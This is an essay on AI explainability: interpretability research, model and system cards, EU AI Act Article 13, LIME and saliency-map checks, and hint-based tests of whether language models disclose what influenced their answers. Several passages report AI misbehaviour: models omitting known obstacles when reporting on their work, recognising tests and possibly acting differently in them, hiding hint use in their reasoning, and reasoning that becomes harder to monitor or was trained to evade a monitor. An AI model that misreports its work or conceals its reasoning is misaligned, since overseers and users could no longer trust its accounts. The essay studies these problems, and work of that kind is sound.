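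The experiments tested only members of the public, on one task with one simple kind of model. An expert with more at stake might use the weights better, as the researchers did. They saw the large weight on bathrooms, predicted that the model would overprice apartments with too many, and designed their test cases accordingly. Knowing the model's structure helped people who had time to search for failures, but not people who had to judge one apartment after another. It might therefore work better for specialists to study the classifier's workings and tell the image analyst which errors to expect.

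The researchers also suggest that designers hide a model's workings until a user asks for them, and have users make their own prediction before seeing the model's. The third experiment gives some support to the second suggestion, although it was mainly designed to measure the weight of advice.

### The illusion of explanatory depth

People with the clear two-feature model did understand it, as their guesses showed. But disclosure can also make people think they understand a system when they don't, an error psychologists call the illusion of explanatory depth. Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil, who named it in 2002, asked people to rate how well they understood everyday devices such as zips and flush toilets, and then to write a step-by-step account of how each one works. People lowered their ratings after trying to write the account. They tended to overestimate their understanding more for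 devices with more visible parts.

The finding about visible parts matters here because transparency makes more of a system visible. *Principles of Explanation in Human-AI Systems* applies the illusion to AI, warning that more explanatory material may make a system seem more trustworthy without improving anyone's understanding of it. For example, the analyst might receive a diagram of the classifier in which arrows connect an image, a feature detector, a threshold and a flag. Because the boxes have familiar names and the order makes sense, the analyst may trust the classifier more but still have no idea what it would do with two trucks parked in fog. In Jacovi and colleagues' terms, the extra trust is unwarranted, because the same diagram would describe a much worse classifier equally well.

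This application to AI is partly an inference from research on household devices. The house-price experiments give it little support, since the rise in confidence was small and did not recur. The review also mentions work by Lamia Alam in which global explanations affected people's final judgements of how well they understood a system. The illusion distorts these judgements, so the IHMC team's tests of prediction and explanation are safer measures of understanding. Trying to explain how something works also seems to correct the illusion, as it did for participants in Rozenblit and Keil's study.

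### How far anyone can explain a large model in late 2026

The developer of a linear model can disclose all of its workings, but developers of large language models, the neural networks behind chatbots and AI agents, don't yet have a complete account of how their models work. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability are trying to produce one by working out what a network's internal parts do and how they combine.

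For years this was the main aim of the interpretability team at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. Lindsey's *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026) describes a substantial shift over the previous year towards research likely to help with AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Google DeepMind's team had already turned away from ambitious reverse-engineering, as *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) explains.

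One reason for the shift at Anthropic is that models now do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Developers look for problems by reading a model's chain of thought, the written reasoning it produces before it answers. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without this written reasoning. OpenAI has also found that GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Users who read a chatbot's reasoning to judge its answer may therefore see less of how it reached that answer.

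Some newer tools translate a model's internal activity into sentences. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that trains two copies of a language model together. One copy turns a snapshot of the original model's activity, a long list of numbers, into a description in words. The other tries to rebuild the numbers from the description alone. If it succeeds, the description must have carried much of the information. When Anthropic audited Claude Opus 4.6 before release, the method helped find cases where the model's internal activity indicated that it was being tested, although its output did not mention this.

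The training rewards accurate reconstruction but does not explicitly reward faithful descriptions, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked their case studies with independent methods. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* argues more generally that if a second model used to explain an opaque one were completely faithful and understandable, the opaque model would no longer be opaque. It concludes that such explanations are either unfaithful or of unknown faithfulness. An imperfect explanation can still point to a real error, but someone has to check it, and most users cannot do so.

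A more optimistic claim drew wide attention in October 2026. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, by Cammarata of the startup Goodfire, argues that most neurons, the small units of calculation that make up a network, are much easier to understand than researchers had believed. A famous neuron in an early image model responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars, and many researchers saw it as evidence that networks pack unrelated concepts together. Cammarata now thinks it responds to a V shape that both share.

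In 2023, Cammarata could interpret only 1.7 per cent of the 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL, an early language model. Cammarata now finds one main meaning for about 70 per cent of a random sample of 500 neurons, according to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher* reports a figure near 90 per cent from a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, a larger and newer model. The audit counted each neuron's two response directions separately. In *I Can See Everything*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz cautions that the 1.7 and 90 per cent figures are not directly comparable.

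Goodfire published a technical companion in November. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) find that short descriptions can capture what neurons do and that neurons' activity is predictable. They also find that this activity is sparse, meaning that a minority of activations account for most of the effect. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (2026), a post by the pseudonymous writer testingthewaters, reports that removing the weakest 92 per cent of activations worsened one measure of the model's performance by only 2.9 per cent.

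The same post raises the question of whether these results would hold for unusual inputs, such as gibberish or malicious prompts. This may matter more to users than average performance, because a description that works on ordinary text could fail on the edge cases where users most need help. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind worries that understanding some of what each neuron does cannot guarantee a complete picture, because a neuron may play another role in combination with others. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimates that researchers understand less than 0.01 per cent of the inner workings of the best models, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of an article in MIT Technology Review. Hilton's estimate and Cammarata's could both be right, because researchers could name what most neurons respond to without knowing how they work together.

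The practical benefits so far go mainly to specialists. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) used individual neurons to detect harmful text. The neurons generally did better than a keyword search but usually worse than classifiers trained for the purpose. They also helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in altered models. Similarly, in the house-price example, the researchers looking for the model's failures gained most from its structure. No one can yet give ordinary users an account of a large model as complete as the two weights were for the price of an apartment.

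### Model cards and system cards

Most users who want to know about a system's design must rely on documents from its developer. Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed the model card in 2019 as a document of a page or two to accompany a trained model. Its nine sections cover details of the model, its intended use, factors that may affect its performance, performance measures, test data, training data, results, ethical considerations, and caveats and recommendations.

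Mitchell and colleagues' most valuable idea for users was that developers should report performance separately for different groups of people, types of equipment and conditions such as lighting. Such a card would give the analyst separate figures for daytime and night-time images. The section on intended use also lists out-of-scope uses, so the analyst might learn that the classifier was not designed for phone video. However, the proposal has no section specifically for failure modes. A developer could mention parked trucks under caveats, but could also fill in every section without mentioning them.

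Large AI developers now publish long documents called system cards, which cover safeguards and safety tests as well as the model itself. Several sections of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), for example, cover problems a user might meet. One is about hallucinations, which are confident statements with no basis in fact, and reports how the model performed on cases that users had flagged. Others are about health questions, deception in coding tasks and what the model does when a search tool is broken.

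These subjects take up a small part of the card. The section on data and training runs from page 6 to page 7, and hallucinations also get about a page. The section on monitorability, or how well overseers can detect misbehaviour from what the model writes and does, runs from page 43 to about page 70. Regulators and safety researchers need that information, but it is of little direct use to someone deciding whether to accept the model's summary of a contract.

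Even a single sentence in a system card can describe a failure mode in terms that any user can act on. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has a section on "blocker deception". In a passage quoted in Mowshowitz's review, *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI says that the new models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to omit known obstacles when reporting on their work. A user who has given one of them a long task therefore has a reason to ask what remains unsolved and to check the result before relying on a report of success.

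The two cards appeared about eleven weeks apart, so users who had learned from the first how the model reports its work would soon have needed to update that knowledge. OpenAI also reports that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of evaluation awareness (the ability to distinguish a test from real use) than its predecessor. If a model behaves differently in what looks like a test, the results in a card are weaker evidence of how it will behave for a user. Mowshowitz expects such tests to become more misleading over time.

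The bigger limitation is that a general-purpose model has too many uses for one document to describe. A system card may accurately describe how often a model invents facts in the developer's tests, but a lawyer would want to know how often it does so when summarising leases. Finding that out requires testing the system on lease summaries.

### What Article 13 of the EU AI Act requires

Article 13 of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to design them so that deployers can interpret the output and use it appropriately. High-risk uses include recruitment, credit scoring and some medical devices. A deployer is the organisation or person that uses the system under its own authority, such as a bank or a hospital. Each system must also come with instructions for use that are concise, complete, correct and clear.

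Article 13 requires much of the same information as the model card, but more detail on failures and on how people should oversee the system.

| Kind of knowledge | Model card (2019 proposal) | Instructions for use under Article 13 |
|---|---|---|
| Structure | Type of model, version and training data | Specifications for input data and, where appropriate, relevant information about training and test data |
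| Function | Intended uses and users, and uses that are out of scope | Intended purpose |
| Behaviour | Results for different groups and conditions | Accuracy and robustness, performance for particular groups where appropriate, and help with interpreting outputs |
| Failure modes | Caveats and recommendations | Known or foreseeable circumstances that affect accuracy or create risks, including misuse that the provider could reasonably foresee |

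Providers must also describe the measures for human oversight, the maintenance the system needs and any planned changes. They do not have to publish the model's internal calculations. If the system can produce information that helps explain its output, the instructions must describe this capability, but Article 13 covers purpose, performance and risk in more detail. These priorities seem sensible given the results of the house-price experiments.

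The Act leaves gaps for individual users. The instructions go to the deployer, so a nurse or loan officer learns about a weakness only if the employer passes the information on. A provider can list only circumstances it knows about or could foresee, which leaves out many edge cases. The Act also excludes systems built solely for military, defence or national security purposes, so an intelligence analyst using one would have no claim to these instructions.

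The dates have been disputed. The Act as adopted in 2024 applied these duties to most high-risk uses from 2 August 2026, and to AI in products already subject to EU safety law from 2 August 2027. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing them to 2 December 2027 at the latest for most uses, and to 2 August 2028 for those products. A bank that bought a credit-scoring system in December 2026 could insist on the instructions under the original timetable, but under the proposed one it might have to negotiate for them in its contract for another year. Buyers therefore need to check which timetable is in force.

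### How complete the documents are

Developers who are required to disclose information about a system may still leave out the useful parts. In a 2024 study, Weixin Liang and colleagues examined 32,111 model cards on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. Developers filled in the section on training most consistently. The sections on limitations and evaluation, the subjects that matter most to users, were among those they most often left empty.

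Researchers at Stanford and other universities compile the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores the makers of large general-purpose models on 100 indicators of disclosure. The average score rose to 58 in 2024 but fell to 40 in the December 2025 edition. The researchers had revised the indicators in between, so some of the fall may reflect harder questions. Companies were especially secretive about training data.

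These scores measure how much a company discloses, not whether users understand it, so a company could score well by publishing hundreds of pages that no user opens. There is less evidence on whether anyone reads the documents. Liang and colleagues added detailed cards to 42 popular models that had sparse cards or none, and found a moderate association with more downloads, which suggests that developers pay some attention to cards when choosing a model. But people who download models usually have more technical knowledge than those who act on the output, and the study did not test whether either group relied on the models more appropriately.

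Long disclosures may hinder users. In the first two experiments, participants who saw the clear house-price model with eight features, the version that displayed the most information, had the worst results on predicting the model's output, following it and estimating typical prices. This comparison was unplanned, and reading a document before starting work differs from looking at weights during it. Even so, a one-page list of known failures might help users more than another twenty pages on the model's architecture.

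### Outside audit

Sellers write most of these documents. A company that chooses which tests to run and which results to publish can mislead readers without writing anything false. Critics made similar complaints about the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary one-page agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight that six companies signed in September 2026. Vishal Mathur (2026) reports in *AI's familiar chorus, 2048-bit RSA and agentic shopping isn't for everyone* that they called it "grading your own homework". Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed the accord and wrote weeks later that nobody should trust self-regulation as a complete solution.

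Some of a seller's disclosures are more credible than others. OpenAI had little to gain commercially from reporting that its new models more often left out known obstacles, so users have good reason to take that statement seriously. Favourable results deserve more caution, and so do omissions. If a card doesn't mention a failure, the developer may have tested for it and found nothing, or may not have tested for it at all.

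Outside audit is the usual reply to this objection. Barkha Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* describes Amodei's proposal that government agencies or licensed third parties carry out mandatory tests of frontier models, the most capable ones. Independent evaluators would work inside the companies with access similar to an employee's, and regulators could block a model if they judged its risks unacceptable. Amodei runs one of the companies these rules would cover, but his position doesn't affect the case for checking a seller's claims.

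The GPT-6 Astra card has sections on outside evaluations by the UK government's AI Security Institute and by Apollo Research, a private organisation that tests AI systems. These evaluations cover monitorability and alignment, meaning whether the model acts as its developers intend. They make the card more credible on those subjects, although readers still get the results through a document that OpenAI publishes.

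An auditor who looks for dangerous behaviour in general has no reason to test a classifier on one agency's photographs. For the analyst to benefit, someone independent of the developer would have to run the classifier on a sample of the agency's images, including night-time ones, and report its errors. The tester would not need to know how the classifier works, but a description of its training data would help them choose which images to test first.

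## Behaviour: explaining one decision and predicting the next

Testing the classifier on a sample of the agency's images can show how often it errs, but the analyst also needs some idea of what it will do with a new image. An analyst who knows that the classifier flags two trucks tail to tail, but not the same trucks ten metres apart, can anticipate its output on a new image. If the classifier then does something else, the analyst has a reason to look more closely. Researchers therefore test people's knowledge of a system's behaviour by asking them to predict its output on new inputs.

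### How prediction tests work

In the basic test, called forward simulation, a participant sees an input and predicts the system's output. The right answer is whatever the system produces, even when the system is wrong. If a classifier labels a husky as a wolf, the correct prediction is "wolf".

*Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (Rong, Leemann and colleagues, 2022) reviews 97 user studies of explanations and describes several variations on this test. The examples here apply them to the image analyst.

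| Test | What the participant does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Forward simulation | Predicts the output for one input | Will this clip produce a flag? |
| Relative simulation | Picks the input that will score highest | Which of these four clips looks most like loading to the classifier? |
| Counterfactual simulation | Changes an input to get a chosen output | Move the trucks until the flag disappears |
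| Feature importance query | Names the features the model uses | Does the paving matter? |
| Marginal effects query | Predicts the effect of changing one feature | Would an open door raise the score? |
| Failure prediction | Predicts whether the output will be wrong | Is this flag a false alarm? |

Failure prediction is closest to the analyst's real problem. Forward simulation, in which people predict the system's output, can overstate how well they understand the system if they already know the subject. Anyone who can recognise loading will correctly predict most outputs of a classifier that is right 95 per cent of the time, so the test needs plenty of cases in which the system errs.

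To find out whether an explanation helps, researchers also need to know how well people predict without it. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) uses a two-phase design in which people predict a model's behaviour before and after they see explanations. If they were right 80 per cent of the time before and 82 per cent after, the explanations would have added little. The predictions should also concern new cases. An explanation of why a clip was flagged reveals that it was flagged, so people could answer correctly about that clip just by reading the explanation.

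In the studies that Rong and colleagues reviewed, explanations tended to make people feel that they understood a model better, but the effects on tests of actual understanding were mixed. How well people felt they understood a model often didn't match how well they did on the tests.

### LIME, step by step

One of the best-known ways of explaining a single decision is LIME, short for local interpretable model-agnostic explanations. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, designed it to work on any classifier without access to its internal calculations. It is an example of what DARPA called model induction. A classifier may follow very complicated rules overall, but for inputs close to one particular image, a simple rule may describe its behaviour well enough. LIME looks for that rule in four steps:

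1. It divides the image into patches and makes many altered copies, each with a random selection of patches greyed out. For a text, it removes words.
2. It runs the classifier on every copy and records the score.
3. It gives each copy a weight, which is larger the closer the copy is to the original.
4. It fits a simple model to the weighted scores. This is usually a sum with one number for each patch, limited to a few patches so that a person can read it.

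Suppose the analyst's classifier has flagged a picture with just two patches, the trucks and the paving of a loading bay. The numbers are invented, but the last column is their actual best fit.

| Trucks | Paving | Classifier's score | Weight | Simple model's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visible | Visible | 0.90 | 1 | 0.94 |
| Hidden | Visible | 0.80 | 0.5 | 0.72 |
| Visible | Hidden | 0.30 | 0.5 | 0.22 |
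| Hidden | Hidden | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0 |

The simple model is 0.22 × trucks + 0.72 × paving, where each patch counts as 1 if it is visible and 0 if it is hidden. The paving contributed much more to the flag than the trucks did. From this, the analyst can predict that an empty loading bay with the same paving will probably produce a flag too, and then test that prediction.

In general, LIME chooses the explanation ξ(x) of an input x by solving

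ξ(x) = argmin over g in G of [ L(f, g, πₓ) + Ω(g) ]

Here f is the classifier and G is a family of simple models, such as weighted sums. L measures how badly a candidate g imitates f near x, and Ω(g) is a penalty for complexity. In other words, LIME picks the simple model with the lowest total of inaccuracy and complexity. For weighted sums, the inaccuracy is

L(f, g, πₓ) = Σ πₓ(z) × (f(z) − g(z′))²

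where z is an altered copy and z′ is the list of ones and zeros that records which patches are visible in it. The weight πₓ(z) equals exp(−D(x, z)² ÷ σ²), where D is the distance between the copy and the original. The setting σ determines how quickly the weight falls with distance, and so how large a neighbourhood the explanation covers. In the authors' version, Ω simply rules out any model that uses more than a set number of patches or words.

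A real image has far more than two patches, so LIME tries only a sample of the possible copies. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) points out that this sampling makes the explanation uncertain, so two runs on the same image may rank the patches differently. Ribeiro and colleagues considered the method fairly robust to this problem because it weights the copies, but they acknowledged two other limits. If a classifier labels photographs "retro" because of their sepia tint, hiding patches can't reveal the reason, since the tint is everywhere. If the classifier's behaviour is complicated even close to the input, no simple sum will describe it faithfully, although LIME can estimate how good the fit is.

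"Why Should I Trust You?" tested LIME's faithfulness on classifiers that used at most ten features for any input, so that the features that mattered were known. LIME found over 90 per cent of them. This is good evidence for simple classifiers but weaker evidence for large neural networks, where nobody has a list of the right features to compare against.

The most useful demonstration in "Why Should I Trust You?", the paper that introduced LIME, involved a classifier that distinguished newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism. It was 94 per cent accurate on test posts, but LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which come from message headers and have nothing to do with religion. "Posting" appeared in 22 per cent of the training examples, and 99 per cent of those were about atheism. On ordinary websites about the two subjects, the classifier was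 only 57.3 per cent accurate. Retraining it without many of these misleading words lowered its accuracy on the newsgroup posts to 88.6 per cent but raised its accuracy on the websites to 69 per cent.

Ribeiro and colleagues then asked people recruited online, who were not machine learning experts, which of the two classifiers would do better in the real world. Each person saw explanations of only six documents, with up to six words highlighted in each. People were good at choosing the better classifier with every explanation method tried, and did best when LIME explained documents selected to cover as many important words as possible. A few well-chosen local explanations can therefore reveal something about a model's general behaviour that the accuracy figures had hidden.

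### The husky and wolf experiment

In the same paper, Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad classifier to tell wolves from huskies, an experiment people still use to explain why explanations matter. They trained it on 20 photographs, chosen so that every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. On 60 further photographs, it predicted "wolf" if there was snow or a light background at the bottom of the picture, and "husky" otherwise, whatever the animal looked like.

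Twenty-seven graduate students who had taken at least one graduate course in machine learning saw ten of the classifier's predictions, eight of them correct. The two mistakes were a husky on snow labelled as a wolf and a wolf without snow labelled as a husky. The students said whether they trusted the classifier to work well in the real world, why, and how they thought it told the animals apart. They then saw the same pictures with LIME's explanations, which highlighted the patches behind each prediction, and answered the questions again. Three independent evaluators read the answers and decided by majority whether each student had identified the snow or background.

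| | Before explanations | After explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Mentioned snow or background as a possible feature | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

The classifier was bad, so the fall in trust was an improvement. The students had speculated about other patterns before they saw the explanations, and afterwards they were more certain about the snow.

The study had no comparison group that looked at the pictures twice without explanations. Some students might have noticed the snow on a second look, particularly after being asked how the classifier worked, though this seems unlikely to account for all 13 who changed their answers. The sample was also small, as the paper says. A bigger reservation is that highlighting parts of a picture reveals this kind of flaw easily. Snow occupies a distinct part of a picture and has an obvious name, so a student who saw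 it highlighted knew at once what was wrong. The analyst would find highlighted patches much harder to interpret if the classifier were reacting to the blur of a particular camera.

### Saliency maps, counterfactuals and examples

A saliency map shades each part of an image according to its influence on the output. One common method calculates how much the score would change if each pixel became slightly brighter or darker. Another, Grad-CAM, uses the activity of a late layer in the network to produce a coarser heat map. LIME highlights patches of the image for the same purpose. When Google's Inception network rated "electric guitar" as more likely than "acoustic guitar" for a picture of an acoustic guitar, LIME highlighted the fretboard, which both instruments have. Such a map can show where the evidence is without showing how the system used it. If the analyst's map highlights two trucks,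 the classifier may have responded to their position, their colour or simply their presence, and each possibility implies a different prediction for the next image.

A counterfactual explanation describes a change to the input that would have changed the output. A bank's system might report that it would have approved a loan if the applicant had earned £3,000 more. A program finds the counterfactual by searching for the input closest to the original that produces a different output. The result is a prediction about a new case, so a user can test it directly. The analyst might learn that the flag would disappear if the trucks stood three metres further apart. But a decision usually has many possible counterfactuals. The one about distance doesn't cover what would happen in fog, and a user who sees only that one may conclude that only distance matters.

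Explanation by example helps the user understand a decision by showing them other cases. A Rutgers University team in the DARPA programme developed a method for choosing these cases, and worked with GE Healthcare to apply it to an algorithm that checked chest scans for pneumothorax, in which air leaks into the space around a lung. Radiologists saw each new scan alongside others that the algorithm classified as showing or not showing the condition. The method is based on Bayesian teaching, which treats the user as a learner who revises their beliefs with each example, and selects the examples most likely to lead that learner to the algorithm's conclusion.

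Turek reports that the radiologists predicted the algorithm's answer better than they predicted the condition itself. This suggests they weren't just diagnosing the patient and assuming the algorithm would agree. The result is encouraging because they were professionals doing a task from their own field. However, Turek's slides give no figures and no comparison with radiologists who saw no examples. The algorithm may have been easier to predict because it followed a more regular pattern than the disease, and the examples may have contributed little.

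Examples let the user see a pattern without having to put it into words, which helps when the relevant features of a scan have no simple names. The user still has to work out what the examples have in common. If every picture the analyst receives shows two trucks on wet ground at dusk, the analyst could misjudge which of these details matters.

### Explanations that look right but aren't faithful

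People tend to judge an explanation by whether it matches their own reasoning. The analyst would look at the trucks, so a saliency map that outlines the trucks seems right. But a program that only traces the edges of objects would outline them too, regardless of how the classifier made its decision.

Julius Adebayo and colleagues showed in 2018 that some saliency methods produce maps that depend little on what the network has learned. They took a trained image network and replaced its learned weights with random numbers, starting with the layers nearest the output and working back. This destroyed what the network had learned, so a faithful map should have changed completely. In a second test, they trained a network on images with shuffled labels, which forced it to memorise arbitrary answers, and compared its maps with those of a normally trained network. Randomising the weights changed the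 maps from plain gradients and Grad-CAM, but maps from the popular method guided backpropagation stayed largely the same and resembled the output of a simple edge detector.

Trust based on such a map is unwarranted in Jacovi and colleagues' sense, because the map would look the same if the network's weights were randomised. But passing the randomisation tests is only a minimum requirement, since a map can depend on the network's weights and still misrepresent which parts of the image mattered.

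### Testing language models with planted hints

A user can ask a chatbot to explain its answer and get a reply in plain English. Many models also write out a chain of thought before they answer. A model generates these explanations in the same way as any other text, so a fluent explanation isn't in itself evidence of how the model reached its answer, even if it seems more informative than a heat map.

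Researchers can't easily observe the true reasons for an answer, but they can create one. Miles Turpin and colleagues introduced the method in 2023, adding features to a prompt that pointed to a particular answer. They found that these features influenced models' answers although the written reasoning never mentioned them. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, used a version with four steps:

1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
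2. Ask again with a hint that points to a randomly chosen wrong answer, for example a statement that a Stanford professor favours it.
3. Keep only the cases in which the model switches to the hinted answer, since the hint evidently influenced those.
4. Check whether the written reasoning acknowledges the hint.

The disclosure rate is the number of acknowledged hints divided by the number of hints that changed the answer. In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues tested six kinds of hint and found rates of 25 per cent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39 per cent for DeepSeek-R1. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) describes earlier tests in which some models were shown to use hints in the question but wrote that they saw none.

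Young extended the test to 12 models whose weights are publicly available, using 498 questions and 41,832 runs. Hints changed the answer in 10,276 cases, and the reasoning acknowledged the hint in about 70 per cent of them. The rate ranged from 39.7 per cent for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 per cent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. It depended little on the model's size, but it did vary with the kind of hint.

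| What the hint stated | Disclosure rate |
|---|---|
| The model gave this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% |
| An expert believes this answer | 53.9% |
| Data attached to the question lists this answer | 69.9% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% |
| Someone obtained this answer without authorisation | 79.4% |

The rates are lowest for hints about what the user or an expert already thinks, which ordinary users give more often than hints such as a stolen answer key. If a doctor writes "my colleague suspects pneumonia" and then asks for an independent opinion, the colleague's view may influence the answer while the stated reasoning cites only the symptoms.

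The rates in these studies are not comparable. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8 per cent in Young's test and 39 per cent in Chen and colleagues'. Young suggests that this was partly because the newer hints were more explicit, and the model or the scoring may also have differed. Even on the same answers, the overall rate was 69.7 per cent when scored by one AI judge and 82.6 per cent when scored by a combination of keyword matching and three other AI judges.

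There has probably been some improvement since the first tests. *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025) found that reasoning models, which developers train to work through problems at length before answering, mentioned hints significantly more often than other models.

For users, the biggest gap in Young's results is between the models' reasoning and their final answers. A keyword search found an acknowledgement of the hint in about 87.5 per cent of the reasoning but only 28.6 per cent of the answers. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93 per cent and zero. Young thinks the models systematically suppress the information. A more mundane possibility is that answers are short and leave out most of the reasoning. Either way, someone who reads only the answer would usually not learn about the hint.

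### Is an incomplete explanation unfaithful?

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object that hint tests mistake incomplete explanations for unfaithful ones. A model's calculations involve too many simultaneous influences for any short text to list. Reasoning that doesn't mention the professor may still describe other steps that led to the answer.

The experiments used three fairly small models. At least 80 per cent of the reasoning failed the hint test and was classed as unfaithful, but other tests often gave different results. One replaces the written reasoning with three dots. If the answer changes, the text was contributing something. Another makes the model unlearn a particular step of the reasoning and checks whether the answer changes. For some models, more than half of the reasoning that had failed the hint test passed one of these other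 tests.

Zaman and Srivastava also had each model produce many explanations of the same answer. With 16 attempts, the chance that at least one mentioned the professor approached 90 per cent for one model but stayed below 50 per cent for the other two. When the hint was hidden in data attached to the question, or in a pattern of black squares beside the answers, extra attempts hardly raised the chance of a mention. Incompleteness therefore seems to explain some of the missing disclosures but not others.

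The distinction matters to researchers who want to know how models work, but less to the doctor, who reads one explanation and needs to know whether the colleague's opinion affected the answer. An explanation that leaves out the deciding factor will mislead the doctor even if everything in it is true.

### Can language models' explanations help predict their answers?

Prediction tests avoid some of this argument because they measure what an explanation conveys, even when it is incomplete. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models on questions about topics such as heart disease, income and moral dilemmas. Each model answered a question and explained its answer. A separate predictor then guessed how the same model would answer a similar question, for example about a patient who differed only in age. It guessed once without the explanation and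 once with it.

They score the result as

gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

The score is the share of the possible improvement in prediction accuracy that the explanation delivers. If accuracy rises from 70 to 79 per cent, the explanation has removed 9 of the 30 percentage points of error, so the score is 0.3. A score of 1 means perfect prediction, 0 means the explanation made no difference, and a negative score means it made predictions less accurate.

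Every model's explanations helped, with gains of 11 to 37 per cent, or about 4 to 11 percentage points in accuracy. Models' explanations of their own answers were also more useful than explanations written by other models that had given the same answer, even when those models were stronger. This suggests that the models have some information about themselves that an outside observer lacks.

But between 5 and 15 per cent of the explanations were so misleading that all five predictors guessed wrong. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose whether a car should continue straight and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It chose to continue, citing a principle of not taking active measures. With the sexes swapped, it chose to swerve. Anyone who believed the stated principle would have predicted that it would continue again.

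In the income questions, explanations were more often highly misleading when a person's education or occupation changed, but no more often when a sensitive attribute (sex, race or age) did. Mayne and colleagues conclude that the models mainly had trouble describing how they used the features most relevant to the task.

The predictors in this study were language models, which read every word of an explanation and don't get tired. People might gain less from the same text, or more if they know the subject. Whether such explanations improve users' own decisions is a separate question. The test questions were also simple, with two possible answers and a short list of facts, so the results may not extend to a chatbot's advice on a long contract.

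### Will written reasoning become less informative?

OpenAI's researchers expect chains of thought to reveal less as models improve. Their paper *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) examines two indirect measures of how much an overseer could learn from them. The first is how well a model solves problems without writing out any reasoning, since a model that can do this has less need to write down its real reasons. The second is how much a model can control what appears in its reasoning, since a model with more control could leave something out.

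Some common ways of improving models increase their ability to work without written reasoning. These include better pretraining, the stage at which a model learns to predict text, and some changes to the network's design. Others, such as reinforcement learning and training on text generated by other models, can increase a model's control over its written reasoning. OpenAI acknowledges that the measures of these two abilities are imperfect, and neither directly shows whether a model's reasoning is faithful. In *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, draganover (2026) gathers further evidence for the link with pretraining and urges all leading developers to publish their own figures.

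The trend may be partly reversible. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, propose an extra stage of training that rewards a model when its reasoning carries information about its output. Roughly, reading the reasoning should make someone better at predicting the output, as in a prediction test. They tried this on three models whose reasoning had become less informative, for example because earlier training had compressed it or taught the model to evade a monitor. The reasoning became easier to monitor in all three. The models were prepared for the experiment, so we don't yet know whether developers can do the same for their largest models without making them less capable.

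### What users can infer from a system's account of itself

If a chatbot's reasoning includes a statement that it followed the colleague's opinion, the doctor should take that seriously. The doctor learns much less when the reasoning doesn't mention the colleague.

Young's figures allow a rough estimate of how often an opinion has changed an answer when no influence is disclosed. Suppose a colleague's opinion would change 30 per cent of a model's answers, which is within the range Young found for hints, and the reasoning discloses this 70 per cent of the time. Of 100 answers, 30 are affected, and 9 of those come without disclosure. If the reasoning never mentions an opinion that had no effect, the other 70 also come without disclosure. So 9 of the 79 answers without disclosure, or 11 per cent, are affected. If the doctor sees only the final answer, and about 29 per cent of affected answers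 disclose the influence, then 23 per cent of the answers without disclosure are affected, compared with 30 per cent of all answers.

Users should be similarly careful with a system's account of its own work, which may leave out obstacles it met. Mowshowitz's review of the GPT-6.2 system card highlights such omissions. OpenAI now tests whether its models conceal or misrepresent obstacles that stop them completing a task, according to its *How we measure alignment*. A user who gets a report of success can open the files, run the program or check the figures, all of which give better evidence than the report.

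Explanations of a decision are harder to check, but users can treat them as predictions. The doctor can start a new conversation, leave out the colleague's opinion and see whether the diagnosis changes. Chatbots can give different answers to the same question, so it is worth trying this several times. If an explanation cites the position of the trucks, the analyst can find images of the same trucks further apart and see whether the flags disappear.

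## Failure modes: why users need to know how a system goes wrong

The analyst can test the classifier's explanations on new images, but has time for only a few tests and needs to know where mistakes are likely. A correct prediction about two trucks in daylight is a poor guide to two trucks in fog. Several researchers, many of them from DARPA's psychology team, argue that users should therefore learn how a system fails as well as how it works. Their argument has four steps:

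1. Trust is appropriate only if it follows the system's competence from case to case.
2. A system's competence is uneven.
3. Knowing how a system works seldom shows where its competence ends.
4. Users therefore need information about its failures.

### Does the argument hold?

The claim about appropriate trust is true almost by definition, but adjusting trust from case to case is useful only if the user has a better option when the system fails. If the classifier beat the analyst on every kind of image, including those it classified least accurately, the analyst would do best to follow every flag. Knowing its weak points would then help only if the analyst had another option, such as asking a colleague or waiting for another image. Users often do know something that the system's data leaves out. For example, a doctor may know that a patient doesn't take the prescribed medicine, while the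 record used by the AI doesn't mention it.

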